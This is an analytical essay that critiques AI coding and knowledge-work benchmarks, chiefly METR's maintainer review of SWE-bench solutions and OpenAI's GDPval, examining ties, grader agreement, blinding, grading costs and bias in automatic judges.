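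METR treats 68% as the score that flawless work would get and divides the models' results by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR reports 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. Without this baseline from known good work, a reader would blame the models for rejections caused by overly strict reviewers.

The division is correct only if maintainers treat good AI-written changes as they treat good human ones and never accept a bad change. The second condition is unlikely to hold, especially for reviewers who can't run the tests. Suppose that they accept a share *b* of the bad changes, and that a share *g* of all the changes they read are good. Then:

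observed acceptance = 0.68 × g + b × (1 − g)

Solving for *g* gives the corrected rate:

g = (observed acceptance − b) / (0.68 − b)

| Share of bad changes accepted (b) | Corrected rate when maintainers accept 34% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 29% |

The first row shows METR's method, which credits the models for every bad change that is accepted and then increases that credit by dividing it by 0.68.

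In the study, the formula has to be applied to the changes that maintainers actually read. They accepted about 39% of those that passed the tests. If they never accept bad work, about 58% of the test-passing changes were good. If they accept one bad change in ten, that share falls to 51%, and the overall gap between tests and maintainers widens from 24 points to about 28. METR didn't measure *b*, but could have done so by including human-written changes with planted faults.

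Other errors could narrow the gap, but correcting for them would not remove it. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for good work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers recognised some of the old fixes and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the models' results need a larger adjustment.

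### Is the gap growing?

METR also reports that the models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests. If that continued, benchmark scores would become more misleading with each new generation of models. But the estimate comes from trend lines through only five models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 points a year.

The difference between the two trends also depends heavily on GPT-5, one of the last models in the series, whose poor code quality lowers the end of the maintainers' trend line. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with an interval from about −20 to 28. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

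The size of the gap is much better supported. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the large gap for pytest may partly reflect that person's strictness. But in all three projects, more code passed the tests than the maintainers accepted.

Entropic Thoughts, a blog, reanalysed the maintainers' decisions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the other four. A flat line predicted better than METR's rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. The blog found no evidence that merge rates had improved since early 2025. But five models are too few to show whether rates rose or stayed flat, because one unusual model among the four used to fit a line can easily tilt it and spoil its predictions.

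### What the models had no chance to do

Each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The 47 human changes were finished versions that projects had already merged. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study measures how much test scores overstate the quality of a model's unaided work. A developer may be able to get much better code from the same model after a few rounds of comments.

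The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. Maintainers normally see the results of automatic tests and style checks beside each proposed change. METR couldn't get the tests and checks to run on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the changes had passed a test-based grader instead. Some of the issues were years old, and a project's standards can change in that time. METR studied one benchmark and one set of supporting software, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

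### Why OpenAI found so many more bad tests

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified casts doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, and many of the flawed tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. If maintainers would have accepted those solutions, METR overestimates the gap between how often code passes the tests and how often maintainers accept it.

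METR tested the assumption on the 31 changes that failed the tests, which covered 27 issues. It found only one issue where the tests had rejected a change that maintainers considered valid. The changes came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI's sample, by contrast, was skewed towards tasks with bad tests, because it included only tasks that o3 often failed. The samples also differ in the projects they cover. Django and SymPy supply 306 of Verified's 500 tasks, according to figures on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, and METR's maintainers covered neither. OpenAI's examples of a narrow and a wide test came from pylint and SymPy.

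The two organisations also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers decided whether they wanted a particular change in their project. A test that requires an arbitrary function name is unfair, but if the change it rejects is also badly written, METR would count the rejection as right.

Maintainers may agree with a test that outsiders find unfair. In the `copy` task, a scikit-learn maintainer might well refuse a change that made the setting work, because the project had decided to phase out the setting. Refusing would be sensible for the project, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model could solve the problem it was given.

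The disagreement affects the size of METR's gap more than its existence. About 42% of the AI-written changes failed the tests. If maintainers had accepted 19% of those, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. It would disappear only if they accepted about 39%, the same rate as for changes that passed.

### Evidence from newer models

Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, expects such gaps to close quickly. He argues that even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR doesn't appear to have repeated the study, since its list of research updates, *Notes*, includes no repeat up to mid-November 2026.

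FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also specified what they would require before merging a solution. Software tests and model judges check each solution against these requirements, and a solution that fails any essential one scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

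One task requires the model to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of multi-line warnings through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output is correct today, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The working code still fails because the maintainer had made consistent use of the function an essential condition.

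FrontierCode results suggest that newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. They can't show whether the gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed, because no maintainer reads the models' solutions and Cognition's announcement gives no score for the tests alone. Cognition also sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that scores a run as zero if the model unfairly looked up a solution online.

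Newer models may have caught up with people at avoiding unneeded changes. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined test-passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified by 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and ran the tests again. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in a model's solution were needed, compared with 86.4% in the human fixes for the same tasks.

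That comparison relies on the tests, which may still pass when a useful block is removed. Goel and colleagues therefore ran extra checks on how the code behaved, and also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the human fix had required. The models' lead of 2.3 points then became a deficit of 4.5. This stricter method favours the human code because it uses the human fix as its standard. Neither version measures whether a maintainer would find the code readable or well designed.

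Merge rates from everyday use are no substitute for expert review either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied changes that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the person who submitted them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median change was merged within half an hour. Merge rates like these mostly show that developers were satisfied with their own work.

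## GDPval: how experts write and grade the tasks

METR's maintainers judged solutions to old, public problems. In GDPval, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, experts write the tasks as well as grade the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. A model has to produce a file like those a client or manager would receive, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare it with a human expert's version.

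### Choosing the occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. The largest was real estate, at 13.8%. Within each sector, it picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where it picked four. To identify digital occupations, OpenAI had GPT-4o classify the tasks that a US Department of Labor database lists for each occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance, were digital.

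GDPval includes registered nurses but excludes physical work. A high score in nursing would therefore mean that a model handles a nurse's documents well, but would not measure its ability to treat patients.

GDPval uses economic data to choose occupations but not to weight them. American nurses together earn about $323 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has five of the 220 tasks behind the published results. A GDPval score is therefore not an estimate of how much of the economy's work a model can do. Patwardhan and colleagues call the benchmark a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. The 220 tasks touch on about 14% of the tasks in the government database.

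Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI affects some fields far more than others and many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their competing benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. That choice makes sense for tracking where the strongest models are most valuable, but OpenAI wanted early evidence of how AI might affect the labour market, and leaving out real estate or government would be odd for that purpose.

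### Writing and reviewing a task

OpenAI required experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them, and those it accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Each occupation had at least five experts.

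Every task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable. For example, the manager of an urgent care clinic might write a task that asks for a four-week staff schedule. She would attach a list of doctors and nurses, their approved leave and the clinic's rules about rest between shifts. She would also submit a finished schedule, based on one she made in her job. The details of this example are invented, but GDPval does include urgent care schedules, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

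An OpenAI model first screens her submission for obvious problems, such as a missing file or a task that looks like it would take only five minutes. She may ignore its suggestions. A generalist then checks that the task follows the project's rules. Another health manager considers whether the task is typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the files provided. If he notices that the request leaves out whether part-time doctors can work weekends, she adds a sentence about it. A third reviewer works with her until the task is good enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

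GDPval's reviewers could ask a task's writer to fix it, which gave them an advantage over the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified. Those developers could only keep or reject bug reports that had been written for another purpose. OpenAI's researchers also checked samples of the tasks that GDPval's reviewers approved. Even so, the graders later rated about 8% of the published tasks as underspecified. Most of the reviewers had been successful task writers, so they may have shared the writers' blind spots.

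### Nine verdicts on each task

Each model attempts a task three times, and three experts grade each attempt. Each model therefore receives nine grades per task, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. OpenAI recruited additional experts for the grading.

A grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables, with ties allowed. This is holistic grading by pairwise comparison. In the clinic example, one grader might prefer the human schedule because the model left a Sunday night uncovered. Another might find the schedules equally usable and rank them as tied, and a third might prefer the model's because it includes a clear summary of overtime.

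Graders also justify their choices in writing. OpenAI grouped these explanations to find out why models lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't provide it. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of bad formatting. The explanations supply some of the detail that an overall verdict leaves out, but only roughly, because each loss got at most one label. A report with both a wrong total and an ugly layout would count under only one of them.

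### The first results and how ties affect them

In the first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than six other models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with experts' work. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 34.1% for o3, both at their high settings. TechRadar described these figures as how often the AI did better than the expert, but they include ties.

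The difference was small then but became important. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons, and broke the figure down:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | +14.3 |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | +17.8 |
| Model wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | +32.1 |
| Model loses | 61.2% | 29.1% | −32.1 |

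More than half of the rise came from ties. Perhaps the model's work had become hard to distinguish in quality from the expert's. But the share of ties would also have risen if OpenAI had changed the graders' instructions or form, and OpenAI doesn't explain the jump. OpenAI also gives a "no ties" score, which rose from 37.1% to 61.0%. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5 on all of these measures, and it beat the human experts more often than it lost to them.

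Ties also mean that a score above 50% doesn't prove that a model outperforms the professionals. With as many ties as GPT-5.2 had, a model that won as often as it lost against the experts would score about 61%.

### Scores in 2026

GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of its comparisons in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

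OpenAI credited "expert human judges" for GPT-5.2's score, but it doesn't say in the two later posts who graded the models. The 2026 scores may not come from people, since OpenAI also has an automatic grader for GDPval. The two posts also don't separate wins from ties. In both, the more powerful Pro version scored slightly lower than the standard one (82.3% against 84.9% for GPT-5.5), so a gap of two or three points at this level seems to be weak evidence that one model is better.

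By July 2026, OpenAI's launch tables no longer included the comparison with human experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports GDPval-AA v2, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks. This version rates models with Elo, a chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,747.8, so under the usual Elo formula Fable would win about 52% of their comparisons. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model made the comparisons.

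GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI's announcement included no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on its own version of GDPval and placed it about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to winning about 44% of comparisons with the older model. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models, so it may have scored lower because it stopped working sooner rather than because it was less capable.

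Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models might surpass the human experts. They wrote that increasingly strong models could replace the experts as the opponent, so that GDPval would have no upper limit. The Elo ratings suggest that this can work. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, enough to win about four comparisons in five, even though GPT-5.5 already beat or tied the experts about 85% of the time in OpenAI's own figures. But OpenAI's table has no rating for the human experts, so it shows which model does better work but not whether a professional would do better still.

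### What is private about GDPval

Experts wrote all 1,320 tasks for the benchmark, so the first seven models tested could not have trained on them. But the results in *GDPval* come from a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for all of these. Only the other 1,100 tasks are private, although OpenAI presents the benchmark as a model of private authorship.

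This didn't affect the first results, because OpenAI tested those models before it released the tasks. But later models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, could have been trained on the exact requests, and OpenAI didn't specify in its posts about those two models which GDPval tasks they attempted.

OpenAI released requests and reference files without the experts' deliverables, so a model couldn't memorize the answers from the release, as it could with the official fixes in SWE-bench. A developer could still have a model attempt each request many times and train on the best attempts. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with reworded puzzles suggests that this might also raise scores on the unpublished tasks, because they have the same format. There is no evidence that any company did this with GDPval. OpenAI has all the unpublished tasks, so keeping them secret restricts only other developers.

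### Can graders tell which work is the model's?

A grader who recognises a machine's work may judge it more harshly or more generously. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names, but many clues remained. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. They reasonably left the wording alone so that graders would see each model's work as it was.

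More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made also contained stray black squares where characters had failed to display. The paper doesn't list this among the threats to blinding, but a professional would be unlikely to submit a file like that, so an attentive grader could often have guessed which one came from the model.

OpenAI doesn't report asking graders which deliverable they thought a human had made. Asking would have taken little effort and shown how often the blinding failed. OpenAI could then have checked whether graders who guessed correctly graded the models' work more harshly. Without this information, the size and direction of any bias are unknown.

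### How much formatting counts

OpenAI tested how much easy improvements, such as removing the black squares, would help. It wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn every page or slide into an image, look at it, and fix any text that was cut off or overlapping. The prompt also told the model not to use a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers, to avoid wordiness, and to compare its files with the instructions before submitting them.

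With the new prompt, GPT-5 inspected its own work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's win rate against the human experts rose by five percentage points.

The prompt also asked for checks of the content, so the five points aren't purely a reward for appearance. In the same round of work, OpenAI also improved the supporting software and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Still, five points would be more than half of Claude's 8.8-point lead over GPT-5 in the first results. Claude stood out for layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions carefully and getting calculations right. Claude led on every type of file except plain text, though plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

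OpenAI also tested Claude and its own models under different conditions. It ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer app so Claude could use a new feature for creating files, and it gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. Claude's first place therefore partly reflects the app it ran in.

Patwardhan and colleagues regard the graders' attention to style and appearance as an advantage of the benchmark. A client who receives a slide with half a sentence missing does have good reason to complain, but such faults are often easy to fix, and a wrong figure in a tidy table may do far more damage. A grader's overall preference combines both kinds of fault, so someone who wants a model to calculate a payroll would learn more from the written justifications than from the win rate.

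### Tasks that explain everything

A GDPval request contains all the context a model needs, and the model has one chance to respond. In most jobs, people have to find out what a manager wants, ask questions and revise drafts. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with others. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and says it is working on more interactive tasks.

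OpenAI tested how much the detailed instructions help by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the work and exactly how the result should look. In the clinic example, the manager might ask only for next month's schedule and attach a folder. Human graders found that GPT-5 did worse on these requests and struggled to work out the context. OpenAI used an earlier version of the 220 tasks for this test, so the scores aren't comparable with its main results.

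GPT-5 received the short version of the request, but OpenAI doesn't describe giving it to any human expert. An expert might also have misread it, so GPT-5's decline doesn't show that people cope better with vague requests. A fair test would require a second expert to work from the same short request, preferably with permission to ask questions. The experiment does suggest that GDPval scores overstate how well a model would handle a hurried two-line email.

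Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Half of the published tasks take an expert five hours or more.

Newer models have not removed these doubts. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the organisation's standard for employees. This doesn't contradict the high GDPval scores, because a GDPval deliverable only has to be as good as one other file, whereas Epoch judged whether it could accept the work from a member of staff. Epoch is also a single employer with an unusual line of business, so its results can't represent GDPval's 44 occupations.

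### One expert's work as the yardstick

All nine verdicts on a task use the same human deliverable. If the clinic manager forgot a public holiday in her own schedule, the model might win all nine comparisons with an unremarkable one. With five published tasks per occupation, one careless deliverable could shift an occupation's score by up to 20 points. The benchmark's results for single occupations are therefore much less certain than the number of verdicts suggests.

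Basing each task on an expert's actual work can also favour the human. The writer may describe, perhaps without noticing, the solution she already has in mind. An equally good solution from someone else might then look slightly wrong because of how the request is worded.

OpenAI could have measured both effects by having a second expert do some of the tasks and sending that work to the graders as if it came from another model. METR did something similar when it mixed merged human code into its study, and found that maintainers accepted only 68% of it. GDPval has no such figure. GPT-5.2's 70.9% is a modest lead if a second expert would win or tie 60% of comparisons with the first, and a large one if that figure would be 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that the human deliverable may itself be unsatisfactory, but only as something their estimates of time and cost savings leave out.

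### How bad the losing work was

A win rate does not distinguish a narrow loss from a dangerous mistake, so OpenAI asked other experts in the same occupations how serious the failures were in a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis | 3% |
| Bad: not fit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
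| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | 48% |
| Better than the human's, so the first grader was wrong | 23% |

About half of the losing work was usable. This supports OpenAI's view that a model can save time even when an expert would have done better, as long as someone checks the result. OpenAI asked for second opinions only on the losses, and other experts would presumably have overturned some of the wins too, so the last row doesn't mean that GPT-5's score should be higher.

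GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a 3% rate among the losses means roughly one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. The true rate may be higher, because nobody rated the severity of mistakes in the deliverables that won or tied. A grader may miss a dangerous error in a polished document, or prefer that document because the human version is worse. The experts didn't rate the severity of mistakes in the human deliverables either, so it isn't known whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often.

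Whether one in 55 is acceptable depends on the job. The clinic could tolerate a bad schedule that someone corrects the next morning, but not a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their estimates of the savings from AI don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh the time saved on all other tasks.

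## GDPval: how far graders agree and what grading costs

Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other about the same model deliverable 70.8% of the time on average. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The five-point difference grows after a correction for chance. It matters because a single expert verdict takes most of a morning, which makes a faster substitute very attractive.

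### What 71% agreement means

To calculate agreement, OpenAI turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders' verdicts H1 and H2:

agreement = average of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two experts' verdicts score 1 if they match, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if one is a win and the other a loss. Suppose three experts grade a model's staff schedule for the urgent care clinic. One prefers it, one calls it a tie and one prefers the manager's own schedule. The three pairs of experts score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average to 33% agreement. OpenAI averaged these agreement scores over all of a model's deliverables that at least two experts had graded.

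The 70.8% figure includes half credits, so the share of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict is lower. It could be as low as 42% if every disagreement involved a tie. But only 3.3% of GPT-5's comparisons were ties, so for models like GPT-5 the share is probably not far below 70%.

In a separate check, OpenAI had experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses, and they reversed 23%. That is close to the rate expected if two experts contradict each other in about 29% of comparisons. In half of those cases, or 14.6% of all comparisons, the first expert would prefer the human's work and the second the model's. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so a second expert should reverse 14.6 / 61.2, or 24%, of the losses. By the same arithmetic, a second expert would have reversed about 38% of GPT-5's wins and ties, so a single verdict in GPT-5's favour was weaker evidence than one against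 it.

### Correcting for chance

Two graders who never opened the files would still agree fairly often. Suppose each of them prefers the model in 35% of cases, declares a tie in 10% and prefers the human in 55%. These rates are assumptions, but they fall between the results of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the first round. If both graders picked verdicts at random at these rates, they would agree 52.5% of the time:

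| Pair of verdicts | How often it happens by chance | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 43.5% | 1 | 43.5% |
| A tie and a win, or a tie and a loss | 18.0% | 0.5 | 9.0% |
| A win and a loss | 38.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 52.5% |

The formula for kappa then gives:

two experts: (0.708 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.39

expert and automatic grader: (0.657 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.28

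The automatic grader reaches 93% of the experts' level of agreement before the correction for chance, but only 72% after it. The figure drops because guessing alone would produce most of the uncorrected agreement, both for the grader and among the experts.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed rates. GPT-5's published results give 0.37 and 0.26. But one set of rates can't represent all seven models, because the weaker ones lost far more often. Random graders would agree more often on lopsided results, so a separate calculation for each model would probably give lower values. The calculation also assumes that the automatic grader prefers the models' work about as often as the experts do, which may not be true.

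Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics but called them "less directly applicable" because GDPval's verdicts are ordered. That objection is fair for basic kappa, which treats two graders who choose tie and win as disagreeing just as much as two who choose loss and win. But Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, published a weighted version in 1968 that gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha, which they also name, has a version for ordered grades and allows for different graders on different items.

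With three evenly spaced grades, the simplest weights for Cohen's weighted kappa are 1, 0.5 and 0, the same credits OpenAI's formula uses. OpenAI in effect calculated the observed agreement for a weighted kappa but did not correct it for chance.

A better argument against relying on kappa alone is that it can be low just because nearly all the cases have the same outcome. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ties aside, two graders who picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. Publishing both kappa and the raw agreement rate for each model would have addressed this.

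### Why agreement falls as models improve

Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts can easily tell weak work from a professional's and seldom prefer it. If a model promises a spreadsheet and doesn't attach one, every grader will notice. But if the model's staff schedule and the professional's are both complete and legal, one clinic manager may judge them mainly on overtime and another on whether nurses can read them at a glance.

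Part of the fall is arithmetical, however. Graders who guessed would agree 78% of the time at GPT-4o's win rate but only about 53% at GPT-5's, so raw agreement could drop a long way between the two models even if the experts judged both equally well. Agreement from guessing rises again once models win more than half of their comparisons. In the GDPval poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons, and guessing at that rate would produce about 62% agreement. A future rise in raw agreement therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that grading had improved.

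The effect of the disagreement depends on its cause. Suppose that one of the two deliverables is always truly better and that each expert independently identifies it 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree on about 70% of comparisons, as GDPval's do, but their mistakes would push every score towards 50%. A model that was actually better on 33% of tasks would appear to win 39%, because experts would wrongly prefer its deliverable on about 12% of tasks and wrongly reject it on only about 6%. Averaging more verdicts would make the 39% more precise but no closer to 33%.

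If the experts instead disagree because professionals want different things, 39% is the right answer, since it is the share of professionals who would choose the model's work. GDPval's results probably reflect both grading mistakes and differing preferences. The written justifications could help separate the two by showing whether a grader overlooked a wrong total or noticed it but valued the clear layout more.

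### What the grading costs

OpenAI's monitoring software recorded how long the experts took. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which comes to $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, nine for each task:

1,980 × 109 minutes = about 3,600 hours

1,980 × $86 = about $170,000

At that rate, the first round of seven models would have cost $1.2 million. The nine comparisons for a single task take about 16 hours, while a professional needs less than seven hours on average to do the task.

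The true cost per hour was probably higher. GDPval's graders are experienced, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experts charge. The estimate also leaves out recruitment, training and the staff who check the grading.

The number of hours was probably lower, because the 109 minutes cover only an expert's first encounter with a task. An expert who grades another attempt at the same task already knows the request, the reference files and the human deliverable. GDPval's graders could also rank more than two deliverables at once. If half of the 109 minutes is spent on the shared material and half on the model's deliverable, ranking seven models' deliverables together would take 436 minutes, or 62 minutes per comparison, and would cut the cost by 43%.

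OpenAI doesn't publish that split, but it reports that the average comparison took more than an hour. At the same wages, grading a model must therefore have cost at least about $94,000. Ranking models together also saves money only when the models are ready at the same time. If a competitor releases a new model a month later, graders have to read the files again.

The time needed for checking also limits how much a professional gains from using a model at work. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole job herself if the draft isn't good enough:

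expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% in this analysis, the expected time is roughly 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the expert's review, and 0.61 × 404 for redoing rejected drafts, or 360 minutes in total. The expert finishes only 1.12 times faster than she would alone. With GPT-4o, she would usually have to discard the draft, so she would take longer on average than working alone. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since users would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

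### OpenAI's automatic grader

The automatic grader is a version of GPT-5 that picks the better of two deliverables. It receives the request and the reference files, and also a rubric, according to the ICLR version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues. OpenAI offers the grader free on a public website, but still recommends human experts and doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. The grader can't go online, so it can't judge tasks that require an internet search, such as finding suitable music. It runs only Python, which rules out three software tasks in other programming languages. It lacks some fonts, so a document may look different to the grader than it would on the client's computer. It also has a limited ability to transcribe speech and processes other sounds poorly.

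OpenAI excluded these tasks from its agreement figures, along with cases in which the grader crashed or returned no valid score, so the 65.7% covers only work the grader can handle. The twelve excluded tasks are only 5% of the total, but they aren't a random sample. The grader can barely process audio, for example, so its scores are a poor measure of how well a model edits audio.

More seriously, the automatic grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models. Some decline is normal, since the experts also agreed less with one another about strong models. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies. These included Claude Opus 4.1, which scored higher than GPT-5, so the quality of the work can't easily explain the difference.

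Patwardhan and colleagues cite Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. A model judge may score an answer higher because its phrasing and layout resemble the judge's own. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the judge can respond to the style without identifying the model that produced it.

An outside test suggests that the grader is too generous to OpenAI's models, which low agreement alone doesn't show. The *GDPval* page of Inspect Evals, a collection of open-source AI tests hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes running GPT-5 at its low setting and sending the results to OpenAI's grader. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. In OpenAI's official results, the same model at the same setting won or tied 34.6% of its comparisons.

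The difference of almost 13 points is too large to be explained by chance in the grading alone, but favouritism may not account for all of it. The outside team gave GPT-5 different tools, so the experts and the automatic grader didn't judge the same files. The grader also scored 219 of the 220 tasks, which must include at least 11 of the 12 that OpenAI had called ungradable. Even if GPT-5 had won all 11 undeservedly, that would explain only about five points.

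OpenAI didn't say who graded GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used its automatic grader, and that grader still favours OpenAI's models as much as the outside run suggests, much of GPT-5.5's lead over other companies' models could come from that bias.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, whose ratings OpenAI quoted for GPT-5.6, uses an AI judge instead of human graders. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, gives models the 220 public tasks and has the judge compare their work. In the original version, the only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The two highest-rated models at that time came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any favouritism towards Google's models wasn't strong enough to put one first. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru, says Artificial Analysis tested whether this judge favoured its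 own work.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the single judge with a panel and gave GDPval-AA more weight than any other test in its overall index of AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in November the system picked one judge for each comparison from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge saw two anonymous submissions in random order, along with the request and reference files. Gemini judged every comparison that involved audio or video.

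A mixed panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If every judge adds nine percentage points to the win rate of its own company's models and decides a third of the comparisons, a Claude model gains three points on average. In a match between a Claude model and an OpenAI model, the advantages cancel out. A model from Meta or a Chinese company gains nothing, because none of the judges comes from its company.

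The ratings show no obvious sign that judges favour models from their own developers. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer, at 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are practically level, although only Claude had a model from the same developer on the panel. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, even though one of the judges was an OpenAI model. This is weak evidence against a large bias, since nobody knows how the models would have ranked with impartial judges. Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel directly on its legal test and found minimal favouritism.

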